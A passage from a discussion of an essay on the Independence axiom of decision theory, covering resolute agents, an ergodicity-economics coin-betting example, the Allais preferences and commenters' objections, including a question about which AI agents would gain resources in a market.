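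Ihor's own example of a resolute agent comes from ergodicity economics, a programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, in which an agent maximizes the long-run growth rate of her wealth. Suppose that each round, a fair coin toss either adds 50% to her stake or takes away 40% of it. If she stakes everything each time, her average wealth grows by 5% a round, but in a typical run she loses about 5% a round and will almost certainly end up with next to nothing. Her long-run growth rate is highest, at about 0.6% a round, if she stakes a quarter of her wealth each time.

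A commenter objected that an expected-utility maximizer with logarithmic utility would also stake a quarter. Ihor replied that if the bets add or subtract fixed amounts instead of percentages, the growth-maximizer becomes risk-neutral, which someone with logarithmic utility never is. The commenter answered that the difference is negligible when the bets are small compared with the agent's wealth, and that when they are large, risk neutrality exposes her to ruin. Even if Ihor is right, his agent is like ours in that a single utility function fits her behaviour in each setting, and at most she needs different functions for different settings.

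A longer criticism of *On The Independence Axiom* accepted that an agent can drop Independence without being money-pumped, but denied that this is a reason to drop it. Expected-utility maximizers also keep to their plans, so Ihor needed a case in which his agent would choose differently if it judged the remaining options afresh, and a reason it should stick to the plan anyway. The critic also noticed that Ihor's explanation of the Allais preferences is backwards. Ihor says that people can take more risk when the part that both options share is a large safety net, but in the Allais lotteries, people take the safe option when the shared part is $1M and the risky one when it is nothing.

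The philosopher Elliott Thornley repeated Gustafsson's objection that a resolute agent either acts against her preferences or changes them. Ihor replied that his agent does neither, because her preferences always concern her whole course of action. Machina's agent could give much the same reply.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked whether AI agents that obey Independence would gain control of more resources in a free market than agents that don't. Another commenter answered that it depends on how we measure success, because agents will do well by whichever measure they maximize, whether that is average resources or something else. The choice of measure can matter a lot. When many agents stake everything on each round of the coin bets, a few become so rich that the group's average wealth is higher than if they had all staked a quarter of their wealth, although nearly all of them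 end up poorer than they began.
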